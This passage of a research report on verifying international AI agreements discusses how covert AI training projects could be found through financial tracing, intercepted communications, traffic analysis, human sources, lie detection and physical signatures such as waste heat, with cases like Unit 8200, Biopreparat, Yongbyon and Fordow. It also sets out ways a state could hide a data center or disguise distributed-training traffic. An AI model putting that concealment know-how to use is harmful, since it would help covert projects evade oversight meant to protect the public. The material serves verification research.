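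State funding is a much larger gap in financial tracing. A ministry can buy Chinese-made chips and chillers from Chinese companies and pay in yuan through a state-owned bank. If that bank filed a suspicious-transaction report, the report would go to the government that was hiding the project. Outsiders would not find the money in published accounts, because $300 million is about a tenth of a percent of China's official defense budget. Foreign investigators have the best chance of seeing a payment when the project buys from abroad, especially in dollars, because dollar payments usually pass through American banks. Each part that China learns to make itself removes a foreign payment and its customs record.

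## How much can be learned from intercepted communications?

Intercepted messages can reveal what a building is for, which images, electricity meters and bank records rarely do. Eight chillers and a 12-megawatt power connection could have several explanations, but an engineer's message that the training run restarts tonight would rule out most of them. The managers of a covert project know this, so they will probably protect their messages more carefully than they hide their cooling equipment.

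Researchers who study AI agreements have paid little attention to interception. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten ways to detect violations, but interception isn't one of them, though the paper mentions getting grid data by espionage. The MIRI draft does count interception among national technical means. Most of the evidence therefore comes from intelligence agencies' work on other targets.

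### From a tapped cable to a finished report

Signals intelligence goes through six stages, and language models make some of them far cheaper than others.

| Stage | What the agency does | What language models change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies signals from a cable, a radio link or a phone company's equipment | Almost nothing, because the agency still needs access |
| Filtering | Keeps items that match a phone number, an address or a keyword, and discards the rest | They can select by meaning as well as by exact words |
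| Decryption | Recovers the content, where it can | Little |
| Transcription and translation | Turns speech into text, and text into a language its analysts read | A huge fall in cost |
| Search | Finds the items that bear on a question | An analyst can ask in plain words |
| Analysis | Works out what the messages mean and whether other evidence fits | Faster drafts and comparisons, which people still need to check |

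Suppose an agency collects a million three-minute calls every hour. Listening to all 50,000 hours of speech as it arrives would take more than 200,000 full-time staff. If one AI chip transcribes speech 100 times as fast as people talk, 500 chips could keep up, at a cost of about $9 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. A language model could then read the transcripts for a similar cost. The speed and prices are assumptions, but a large agency could afford the work even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

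The best official figures on how much people actually read are old. In August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked documents about its programs, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a short paper on its work. It put the internet's traffic at 1,826 petabytes a day, and said the agency "touched" about 1.6% of this and selected 0.025% of that part for review. This works out at 29 petabytes touched and about 7 terabytes selected each day. (The paper gave the final share as 0.00004% of world traffic, but its own percentages multiply to 0.0004%.)

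Seven terabytes of plain text would be about a trillion words. Most of the selected data was presumably video, images and attachments, but if only 1% was text, it would have taken more than 100,000 people to read each day's text. The NSA cited the small percentages to reassure people about privacy, but they also suggest that it may have collected a lot of material it never understood.

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

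Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, made the best-documented attempt to store a whole population's calls. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a joint investigation in August 2025, published as The Guardian's *A million calls an hour* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and drew on leaked Microsoft documents.

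The project grew out of a wave of attacks in 2015 by young Palestinians, many of them unknown to the security services, so watching known suspects could not have stopped them. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the unit, responded by "tracking everyone, all the time", in the words of an officer who worked for him. One system from this period, "noisy message", scanned texts between Palestinians in the West Bank and gave each message a risk rating based on suspicious words.

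Phone calls took up much more space than texts. According to +972 Magazine, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. From 2022 it could store the calls of millions of people in a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud, typically for a month and longer when needed. Once the unit took an interest in someone, an officer could play back his calls from before anyone suspected him. An agency looking for a covert AI project would value this ability highly, because after noticing a suspicious data hall it could listen to what the builders had said the month before.

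Officers described their goal with the slogan "a million calls an hour", but The Guardian reports millions of calls a day, which implies a lower average. In July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units. A later Guardian article, quoted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*, puts the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 140 million hours at the same rate. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 70,000 years to listen to 140 million hours of calls.

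*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how the Israeli military made intercepted communications usable. An intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages. He said he could search the text for terms and patterns, or for passages in which people gave each other directions, and then check the results against the military's targeting systems to find a location. In March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

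+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had also set out to build its own large language model. The officer who presented himself as the project's leader said that existing models could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. OpenAI had also refused to let the unit run its model inside an offline system. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words. Even a call about meeting outside a school was useful for training, because the internet has little transcribed everyday Arabic.

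The unit wanted a model that could answer questions about specific people. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had deployed it, so how well it works is not publicly known. Smaller models were already translating spoken Arabic into Hebrew and picking out people whose words suggested "troublemaking". Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the results and choose whom to arrest without going through the unit's linguists.

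Several sources insisted that the archive had prevented attacks, but they gave no cases that an outsider could check. It did not prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led fighters killed nearly 1,200 people. Critics blamed Sariel for favoring exciting technology over older methods, and he resigned in 2024, accepting responsibility for the unit's part in the failure. Later in October 2023, CNN reported, citing people familiar with Israeli intelligence, that a small group of planners had used wired phones in Gaza's tunnels for two years. If that is right, some of the most important conversations never reached the archive.

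The reported errors are individual cases, so they don't give an error rate. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, retold the Associated Press's findings on Democracy Now!, saying that a system had mistaken a word meaning "payment" for "payload", which put people on a target list. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can invent text, but the records do not show which OpenAI models the military used. +972 Magazine gives a 10% error rate for Lavender, a different Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants, but that figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the transcripts.

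The Israeli military says that Microsoft has not worked with it on storing or processing data. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and had disabled some of the services. Microsoft checked only its own business records and did not open the stored files, citing customer privacy. An outside law firm finished the review, also without opening the stored files, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The evidence that Israel stored a great deal of data is therefore strong, but the account of what officers did with it comes mainly from anonymous insiders.

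Collection was the easy part for Unit 8200 because Israel controls Palestinian telecommunications infrastructure. China and the United States do not control each other's phone networks. An agency searching for a hidden data center in a rival state would intercept a smaller and more haphazard sample of that state's calls, however good its transcription software was.

### Why the important messages may be unreadable

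Whoever controls a phone network can usually listen to ordinary calls on it, but end-to-end encryption scrambles each message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* notes that this protection was once available almost only to governments and rich companies, whereas anyone can now download practically unbreakable encryption for free.

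More computing power would not make it practical to decrypt intercepted messages by trying every key. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4×10^38 possible values. A machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An AI analyst would do better to look for mistakes in the encryption software, but a careful project would use well-tested software.

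The alternative is to break into a phone or computer and read the messages where they are unencrypted. Cyber intrusion could produce better evidence than any intercept, because a list of scheduled training jobs would show what the data hall is for. Intruders often get in through deception, such as a message imitating a colleague, and AI could make that deception more convincing. But an intrusion has to succeed against a particular system, and if the defenders discover it, they will know someone suspects them.

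The project could block most remote intrusion by putting its chips on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connections. Staff would work on site, leave their phones at the entrance and carry data in by hand. *Espionage in Our AI Future* cites information on air-gapped systems as an example of what only human sources may be able to obtain.

Cutting a covert site off from outside networks makes it harder to maintain. If a network switch fails, a supplier who could have diagnosed the fault remotely in an hour may have to send someone. The chiller installers, truck drivers and caterers who serve the site will also keep using ordinary phones. Interception is therefore more likely to pick up communications from these outside workers than from the project's core staff, and the outside workers may not know what the building is for.

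### Why readable messages may still mislead

Code words defeat a simple keyword filter. If the managers call their chips "pumps" and the training run "the pressure test", a search for AI vocabulary finds nothing. A language model has a better chance because it could notice that these pumps need fiber-optic cables and arrive eight to a box, as AI chips in a server often do. Speakers who avoid such details would leave it much less evidence.

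Slang causes the same trouble even when nobody is hiding anything. Chinese engineers commonly call AI chips "cards", and some jokingly call training a model "refining pills", after the alchemists who tried to make an elixir of life. Translated literally, a conversation about training a model could seem to be about bank cards and medicine. Current language models probably know these two expressions but are less likely to know a phrase that one team invented last month.

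People who work together also leave out what they both know, so an intercepted remark like "Half of it is down until Thursday" could refer to a computing cluster, a bottling line or a school's heating. An AI analyst could look up both speakers' employers and read transcripts of their earlier calls much faster than a person could. But it might also settle on the explanation its users had asked it to look for, and a human analyst who saw only a confident summary would have no way to notice.

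The hardest problem may be that there are no known covert sites to test a filter on, which also limits image screens. Developers of a filter for violent threats can test it against past attacks, but developers of a filter for covert AI training would have to use conversations from ordinary AI companies, perhaps with volunteers acting out the secrecy. A filter built this way could easily learn to recognize AI engineers in general, and then nearly all of its flags would be false alarms, as with flagged buildings.

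### What traffic shows when the content is hidden

Encryption hides what a message says but usually not who sent it, who received it, when, or how large it was. Studying these records, known as traffic analysis, could connect companies that have no common owner on paper. If the property firm that leases a windowless hall, the trading company that bought its chillers and the importer of its servers all called the same unlisted number in the week the power was switched on, the pattern would suggest a link even if analysts didn't know what was said. Agencies can also use these records to follow individual researchers.

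The volume of the hall's own traffic also helps show what the hall is used for. A cloud provider exchanges data with thousands of customers all day, while a training run can go for weeks with almost no outside traffic once the data is on site. A 12-megawatt hall with very little traffic is therefore unlikely to belong to a cloud provider. It could still be a cryptocurrency mine, but a mine has to stay in contact with its currency's network, usually through a mining pool (a service that combines the work of many miners), so a hall with no outside contact would need another explanation.

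Distributed training would produce more traffic because the sites have to share what each has learned. The amount depends mainly on how often they share it. The table assumes that two sites are training a model with 100 billion parameters and that each training step takes 10 seconds. For comparison, a high-definition video stream needs about 5 megabits per second.

| How the sites exchange results | Data sent each way per exchange | Average rate each way | Equivalent in video streams |
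|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, 16 bits per number | 200 GB | 160 gigabits per second | 32,000 |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits per number | 200 GB | 320 megabits per second | 64 |
| Every 500 steps, compressed to 4 bits per number | 50 GB | 80 megabits per second | 16 |

An agency with access to the cable would easily notice the traffic in the top row. The traffic in the bottom row is about what a small hotel might use in the evening, but its pattern would stand out more than its volume. The two sites would each send the other 50 gigabytes at the same time every 83 minutes, day and night, whereas ordinary backups mostly go one way. Software could search for this pattern in the traffic records that network operators keep, and check whether the two sites' electricity use changed at the same moments.

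The project could hide the regular timing of its exchanges by mixing them into a constant stream of meaningless data, which would cost almost nothing at 80 megabits per second. It could also route the traffic through intermediate servers to hide its destination, or use a private fiber line that an outsider would have to tap physically. As with power swings, finding the pattern would be strong evidence of covert training, but failing to find it would be only weak evidence that no training was taking place.

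### Who pays for bulk collection?

Bulk collection means copying communications without first naming the people to watch. No general treaty forbids states from spying on one another in peacetime, so most limits on bulk collection come from national law and, in Europe, from human rights law. These limits are usually stricter for collection on a government's own residents than on foreigners abroad.

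In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception was not unlawful in itself. It found that Britain's earlier system had violated the right to privacy, partly because no body independent of the government had to authorize the interception. In the United States, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022 told agencies to prefer targeted collection and allowed them to use bulk signals intelligence for only six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage, cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction. Covert AI training was not on the list, although under the order the president could add to it. An agency might also argue that a particular project fell under one of the existing purposes.

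Agencies defend bulk interception mainly by arguing that nobody can name an unknown suspect in advance. Sariel gave this reason for storing everyone's calls, and it applies just as well to a secret laboratory. Agencies add that software discards nearly everything before a person sees it. David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed Britain's bulk powers for the government in 2016, saw classified case files and concluded that bulk interception was vitally useful.

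In 2014, by contrast, a US federal privacy board examined the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records and could not identify any threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the program the next year. Anderson was mostly judging the interception of foreign communications, while the board was judging records of Americans' calls, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the value of bulk collection varies widely between programs.

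Critics also object to what agencies do with the data. Intelligence sources told the Guardian and +972 Magazine that officers used the Palestinian archive to find grounds for arrests they already wanted to make. The sources added that some in the unit said others had used it for blackmail. One officer said almost no one in the territories was "clean" any longer. +972 Magazine reports that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which requires no charge or trial and lasts for renewable six-month terms. Human Rights Watch (2025) cites the archive's reported use in choosing bombing targets to argue that Microsoft should avoid contributing to abuses. The Israeli military says it operates within international law.

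Cheap transcription makes this worse because a shortage of linguists used to limit how many people an agency could listen to. Assurances that people see only a tiny share of the data are also much less comforting when software can read all of it.

The case for bulk collection looks weaker for data centers than for lone attackers. An attacker with a kitchen knife may decide the day before and leave no trace outside their communications. A large data center takes months to equip and needs chips, power and cooling, so an agency can often start from a building or a shipment and intercept only the communications of people connected with it. Stored calls would still help the agency look back at the months before it became suspicious. They would help most with small sites, where other evidence is weakest, but finding those sites would mean searching the most people's communications.

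If a filter screened a million engineers and suppliers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 1,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. Some could lose a visa or a job without learning why. If one of them lived in the state under investigation and word leaked that a foreign agency was interested in him, his own government might treat him as a spy.

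## How would a hidden research team be found?

A hidden research team could be harder to find than a hidden data center because much AI research needs few chips. According to an early analysis cited by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developers made and tested about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Neither satellites nor power records would reveal such a team, so an agency would have to look for the people.

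The institute's treaty researchers estimate that of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI.

One member of the team's gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI. If he is right, inspectors could do a lot by checking on 500 named people, which he thinks doesn't look very hard. But the thousands of remaining researchers would still make a year's progress every three years, and a government could staff a covert project with talented people who are not on the list.

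### Watching for people who go quiet

An AI analyst would first build a record of each researcher's papers, co-authors, employers, cities and conference talks. It would then look for people who stopped publishing, took a job that didn't fit their skills, or moved somewhere for no obvious reason.

Outsiders have already done some of this work by hand. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, names the institutions and people behind China's work on more general AI, describes about 30 organizations, and sets out a pilot project for monitoring their progress. The researchers relied on open sources, many of them in Chinese, but the organizations they studied were not hiding.

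Suppose a country has 10,000 researchers who publish regularly, and a covert project recruits 100 of them. In an ordinary year, 20% of researchers stop publishing because they join a company, change fields or retire. The AI analyst would find about 2,080 people who had gone quiet, and only 5% of them would work for the project. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Several colleagues who stop publishing at the same time are a better clue than one who does. Suppose 12 people regularly write papers together on distributed training, and 10 of them stop publishing in the same year. If each had an independent 20% chance of stopping, ten or more would stop in only about 1 in 220,000 such groups. But colleagues don't leave independently. A start-up might hire most of a team at once, so the AI analyst would have to check for an employer that could explain why they stopped.

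A start-up usually advertises its researchers to attract investors. If the ten researchers had instead moved to a small city to work for an institute of agricultural machinery near the windowless hall with the 12-megawatt connection, the agency would have good reason to investigate both the institute and the hall. It still could not be sure they were training an AI model, because a military radar laboratory might recruit the same people just as quietly.

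Watching for researchers who stop publishing works worst on the people who matter most, because leading companies keep much of their research secret, which means many of their staff already publish little. A change of employer or city would be more informative about these people than a lack of papers.

### What Georgy Flerov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made the best-known inference of secret research from a gap in publications. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. He later noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist whose calculations had helped launch the British bomb project, recounts this in *The New York Review of Books*, drawing on David Holloway's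 history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

Flerov was right. The editors of *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, were withholding papers that might help German scientists build a bomb. They did not publish these papers until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

The silence did not show where the project was or how far it had got, and Peierls doubts that Flerov's letter alone would have changed Soviet policy. Moscow already had much better evidence. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says that in October 1941 a Soviet agent passed on a secret British report explaining that a bomb was possible with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium.

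Soviet leaders did nothing with the report at first, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap because his British agents' information seemed too good. Stalin ordered a project only in September 1942, after he had also received intelligence about German work on a bomb.

Officials consulted several scientists before that decision but did not tell them about the intelligence. The physicist Igor Kurchatov saw the British report only that autumn, and judged that very good physicists had written it. An AI analyst with access to both the journals and the agent's report could have connected them in minutes. The Soviet Union had people who could do this in 1942, but its secret police kept the report from them.

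Flerov was watching a small field in which scientists usually published quickly, and the American editors did nothing to disguise the gap in publications. A covert AI project could hold back some of its recruits' finished papers and release them one at a time, or have a language model write minor papers in their names. A publication gap is therefore likely to expose only a project whose managers haven't thought about it.

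### What Biopreparat hid

The Soviet Union later hid a much larger program behind institutes that appeared normal. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did some civilian work, but its main purpose was to develop diseases as weapons.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The US government did not believe it, but still had little idea how large the Soviet biological weapons program was.

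In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons organization. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied that the weapons program existed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States that year and later estimated that the organization had employed about 30,000 people.

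Photographs could not show what Biopreparat's buildings were for, because factories for vaccines and for biological weapons use similar equipment. An insider could explain their purpose. A data hall is hard to identify for the same reason. Unlike Biopreparat, which did not depend on a few foreign suppliers, a covert AI project might need imported chips that investigators could trace.

An AI project could also be far smaller than the Soviet atomic project became. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had around 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and official figures put it at over 600,000 by 1951. About half of those were prospecting for or mining uranium. A state that already owns enough AI chips could skip the equivalent stage.

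### Would somebody talk?

The chance that someone exposes a project depends on how many people know about it. If each of n people has a probability p of giving outsiders a useful account in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 200 people and p = 0.5%, this is 63% a year. With 20 people it is 10%.

Nobody knows the value of p, but Biopreparat suggests it can be tiny in a closed state. If one employee in 10,000 had given a useful account each year, a workforce of 30,000 would have produced three a year. Instead, about 15 years passed before a senior insider defected. Biopreparat was smaller in its early years, and agencies may have had lesser sources they never disclosed, but neither explains much of so large a gap. Most employees knew little outside their own laboratory and could not travel freely. A covert AI project could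 impose the same restrictions.

AI researchers may have unusual reasons to talk. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organization RAND, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that many potential sources are conflicted about their work. An appeal to help the West beat China might not persuade them if they fear that AI could destroy humanity. Mulligan advises recruiters to argue that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. He also wants every CIA case officer, who recruits and runs agents, to have basic training in AI, because an untrained officer might hear something important and not report it.

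Whistleblowers come forward without being recruited, but they need a safe way to do so and a reason to think the project is wrong. An employee whose company is deceiving its own government could go to the police. An employee of a secret state project would have to reach a foreign government, and the project might not be breaking any rule if no treaty is in force. A treaty would give such employees a violation to report, and its members could offer them asylum and money.

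Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Once every state can easily collect and analyze images and messages, he expects the advantage to come from what only people can provide, such as knowledge of leaders' intentions. He also expects fake messages to far outnumber real ones. If a state generated ten fake phone calls for every important real one, a human source might be able to identify the real ones. The Washington nonprofit SCSP similarly argues in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) that only human sources reliably reveal intent.

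The point about advantage over rivals matters less here, because an agency searching for a covert project doesn't care whether other agencies could find it too. The point about fake calls is more relevant, since a source inside the project could confirm what an intercept seemed to show. But although AI could make such a source more valuable, Mulligan also describes how it could make recruitment more dangerous, with cameras modeling the movements of suspected officers and software identifying everyone they pass in the street.

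AI also makes it easier to pose as a source. Mulligan warns that a fabricator with a plausible job title could use a language model to write a backstory and an endless supply of false reports. An agency could test someone who claimed to work in the windowless hall by asking about details it already knew, such as the number of chillers or the date the power came on. Soviet scientists checked everything themselves even when Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and one of their best sources, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.

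### Could a machine tell who is lying?

With a reliable lie detector, inspectors could simply ask senior officials whether a covert project existed. In the *AI 2040* story, better lie detectors are one reason governments are confident by 2040 that nobody is running such a project. *Plan A*, a list of research ideas from AI Futures Project, includes lie detectors among its "AI Silver Bullet" technologies and calls for developing them faster. It acknowledges that they have downsides, and calls for the work to be done openly so that no single government or company can control them.

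Current evidence doesn't support much confidence in AI lie detection. Mulligan cites a 2025 AI model that used facial movements, gaze and head position to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it would do worse in the field. An official hiding a state secret has more to lose than a volunteer told to lie for an experiment, and may have practiced the answer for months. *HUMINT*, a review of technology for human intelligence, concludes that researchers haven't yet shown that machine-learning lie detection works well enough outside the settings where they tested it.

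Older methods of lie detection have a poor record too. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied several methods newer than the polygraph, including radar, thermal imaging and eye tracking. It found most of them unproven and none mature, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2021). The polygraph did much better than chance when examiners asked about a specific incident, but it was not useful for screening people.

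Even a very accurate machine can flag more innocent people than guilty ones when few of the people screened are guilty. Suppose inspectors question 5,000 researchers, 20 of whom secretly work for a covert project. If the machine is right 98% of the time for both groups, it flags all or nearly all of the 20, but also about 100 innocent people. Only about one in six of those flagged is guilty. At 70% accuracy, it would catch 14 and wrongly flag about 1,500. Most flagged people would be guilty only if the machine wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4% of the innocent.

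Questioning a few senior people about one suspected site would avoid most of this problem, and polygraphs do best on specific questions like these. But the accused government would have to make those people available, and it could send officials who didn't know about the project and would therefore pass the test.

### When AI does the research

Automated research would make almost every method in this section less useful. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect verification to become harder once AI systems can do much of the research, which is one of their main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. When they wrote this, people still did most AI research, but companies have since handed more of it to their AI systems.

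If automation cut a team from 200 people to 20, the formula above would put the yearly chance of a leak at 10% instead of 63%. Twenty people going quiet would also be much harder to notice than 200. If AI systems supplied most of the expertise, the team might not need famous researchers, so a list of the top 500 would no longer be a good guide to whom to watch.

The AI systems might not need many chips. Two hundred people working 2,000 hours a year each put in 400,000 hours, which 46 AI systems could match by running nonstop at a human pace. If each system needed one H100, together they would draw less than 0.1 megawatts. Even at ten chips each, they would draw well under 1 megawatt, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary business's load using satellites and power records.

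Experiments would also need chips, and a shortage would slow the team. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make progress about six times slower in a period when AI systems were speeding up their own development, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A small automated team could stay hidden, but it would probably fall behind openly run projects unless it found much more computing power.

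Under a treaty, inspectors could look for the team's results instead of its members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes that inspectors compare the code of every training run above 10^22 FLOP, probably using software, with a list of approved AI techniques. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. A project that tested its ideas only on its own hidden chips would escape this check.

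## Which ways of hiding a data center still work?

A state that has gathered enough chips for a covert project could put them in a converted factory, a new building beside a dam or reactor, an underground hall, or sealed capsules on the seabed, or it could train one model across many small sites.

The table compares these routes for a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents. No public study estimates costs for all five on the same basis, so most of the cost and delay entries are rough judgments. The seabed row draws on *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026). The last row draws on a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* by Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI.

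| Route | Extra cost | Extra delay | Main trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted factory | Low | Little, and perhaps less than for a new building | Power and cooling that don't fit the stated business |
| Beside a dam or reactor | Low | Little | A new hall at one of a limited number of known sites |
| Underground hall | High | Years, if the owner has to dig | Excavated rock, tunnel entrances, warm water or air |
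| Seabed capsules | Very high | Long, with slow repairs afterwards | Shipyard work, cable ships, visits for maintenance |
| Many small sites | About 3 times as much for 10^25 FLOP, and far more for larger runs | Runs lasting up to two years | Many purchases and many people |

None of these methods hides the chip purchases, and training across many small sites takes more chips. An agency that knew 100,000 chips had gone missing would therefore have reason to search even if no building looked suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be difficult to conceal, but they could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They say researchers have studied concealment too little to be confident about its limits.

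### Why heat is the hardest thing to hide

The owner of a hidden site can generate its own electricity, buy equipment through shell companies and send instructions by courier, but the heat still has to leave the building as fast as the chips produce it. The rock around an underground hall would absorb little of it, because heat travels only a meter or two through rock in a month.

A hall with 100,000 H100s gives off about 150 megawatts. If the owner pumps river water through the cooling system and returns it 5 °C warmer, the flow has to be

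150,000,000 watts ÷ (4,180,000 joules per cubic meter per °C × 5 °C) ≈ 7 cubic meters per second.

Cooling the data center would take enough river water to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about six minutes. The water would fit through a pipe roughly two meters wide, which the owner could bury. An observer might still see construction on the riverbank, the pumping station, and a streak of warm water below the outlet.

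How long the warm streak lasts depends on the river. A small river carrying 20 cubic meters a second would warm by almost 2 °C, which local anglers might notice. One carrying 1,000 would warm by less than 0.04 °C once the water had mixed. A thermal satellite with 100-meter pixels would probably miss the streak in either case, because each pixel would also include the banks. Images with 3.5-meter pixels might show it, but the analyst would need to know which stretch of river to photograph. Even then, the warm water would show only that something nearby gives off heat, which could be a paper mill, chemical plant or power station.

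Cooling with air that leaves 15 °C warmer than it entered would take a much larger flow, about 8,300 cubic meters a second. At 10 meters per second, the outlets of an underground hall would need a combined area of 830 square meters, or about three tennis courts. Evaporating water would take about 5,000 tonnes a day and could produce visible clouds in cold weather. A large underground site would therefore almost certainly need a river, a lake or the sea. A site with 10,000 chips would need a tenth of each of these flows, and its river water intake of 0.7 cubic meters a second would be ordinary for a factory.

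### Converting a building: Yongbyon

In November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, into a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. He looked down through a window at rows of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for reactors or bombs. His hosts said there were 2,000 and that they were running, which he could not check.

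Satellites had photographed the building for years. It was part of a plant that had made fuel for the site's reactor, and international inspectors had worked at the complex until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. The North Korean hosts said the conversion began that month and took about a year and a half. Satellite images could show that the roof had been renovated, but not what was inside.

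The United States had suspected since at least 2002 that North Korea was working on enrichment, partly because of what it was buying abroad, but the purchases didn't show which building housed the program. Hecker also doubted that the North Koreans could have set up so many machines so quickly without practicing elsewhere, which would mean there was another site that nobody had shown him.

Hiding a data center in a converted building would be harder than hiding centrifuges, which use very little electricity. The centrifuges Hecker saw needed well under a megawatt, based on the capacity his hosts claimed. Someone converting a building for 100,000 chips would need one that already had a huge power connection and a way to get rid of the heat, such as an aluminum smelter or a large paper mill. An agency could check every such plant in a country for missing deliveries and shipments. For 10,000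 chips, it would have many more factories to check.

Teague and colleagues consider disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building easier than hiding it underwater or underground. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, staff can come and go without attracting attention, and there is little construction to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors with access to a data center could check its design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at declared plants. That would not help with an undeclared data center disguised as a factory.

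### Digging in: Fordow

On 25 September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had written to the International Atomic Energy Agency about it only four days earlier. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years.

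Burying the plant hid the machines from cameras but did not hide the digging. The atomic agency later told Iran that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran said it did not decide to build an enrichment plant there until 2007. The images showed tunnel construction, but the tunnels could have been for storage or a military command post. Governments needed other intelligence to identify the site as an enrichment plant, and they have never published most of it.

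An underground hall for 100,000 chips needs at least 10,000 square meters for the servers. If the hall were 6 meters high, the builders would have to remove 60,000 cubic meters of rock, which would swell to about 90,000 once broken up. That would fill about 9,000 trucks carrying 10 cubic meters each, not counting the rock from access tunnels or space for transformers and pumps. Using an existing mine would avoid most of the digging and provide an innocent explanation for the trucks.

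Agencies can also use geophysical sensing, which includes measuring vibrations, to detect underground construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this as a method already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a site it could find, and a sensor has to be fairly close to pick up the vibrations of drilling.

Fordow stayed out of public view for at least three years of construction, but it became public before it had enriched any uranium. An underground data center would be harder to hide than Fordow once it was running, because it would have to discharge hundreds of times as much heat. However, people know about Fordow because its secrecy failed, and about the Yongbyon hall because its owners chose to reveal it, so the two cases can't show how many underground or converted sites stayed secret.

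### Beside a dam or a reactor

A site next to a power plant gets electricity without a long transmission line, and the plant's cooling water can carry away the data center's heat. A dam with a 100-meter drop needs about 170 cubic meters of water a second to generate 150 megawatts. If all the heat from the chips went into that water, it would warm by only 0.2 °C.

A data center could hide its heat in the heat from a nuclear plant. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity discards about 2,000 megawatts of heat. The heat from 100,000 chips would increase that by 7 or 8 percent, which could easily pass for normal variation in the reactor's output. Teague and colleagues cite a study in which satellites tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt South Korean nuclear plant as far as 100 kilometers away. Observers would expect a plume from such a plant, and a slightly warmer one would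 not suggest a data center.

Mixing a data center's waste heat with a power plant's discharge works well against thermal sensors but less well against someone who measures how much electricity the plant sends to the grid. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor ran at full power but sent out only 850 megawatts, sensors near the power lines might reveal the missing 15 percent. The owner could explain the gap as maintenance or as supply to a local factory.

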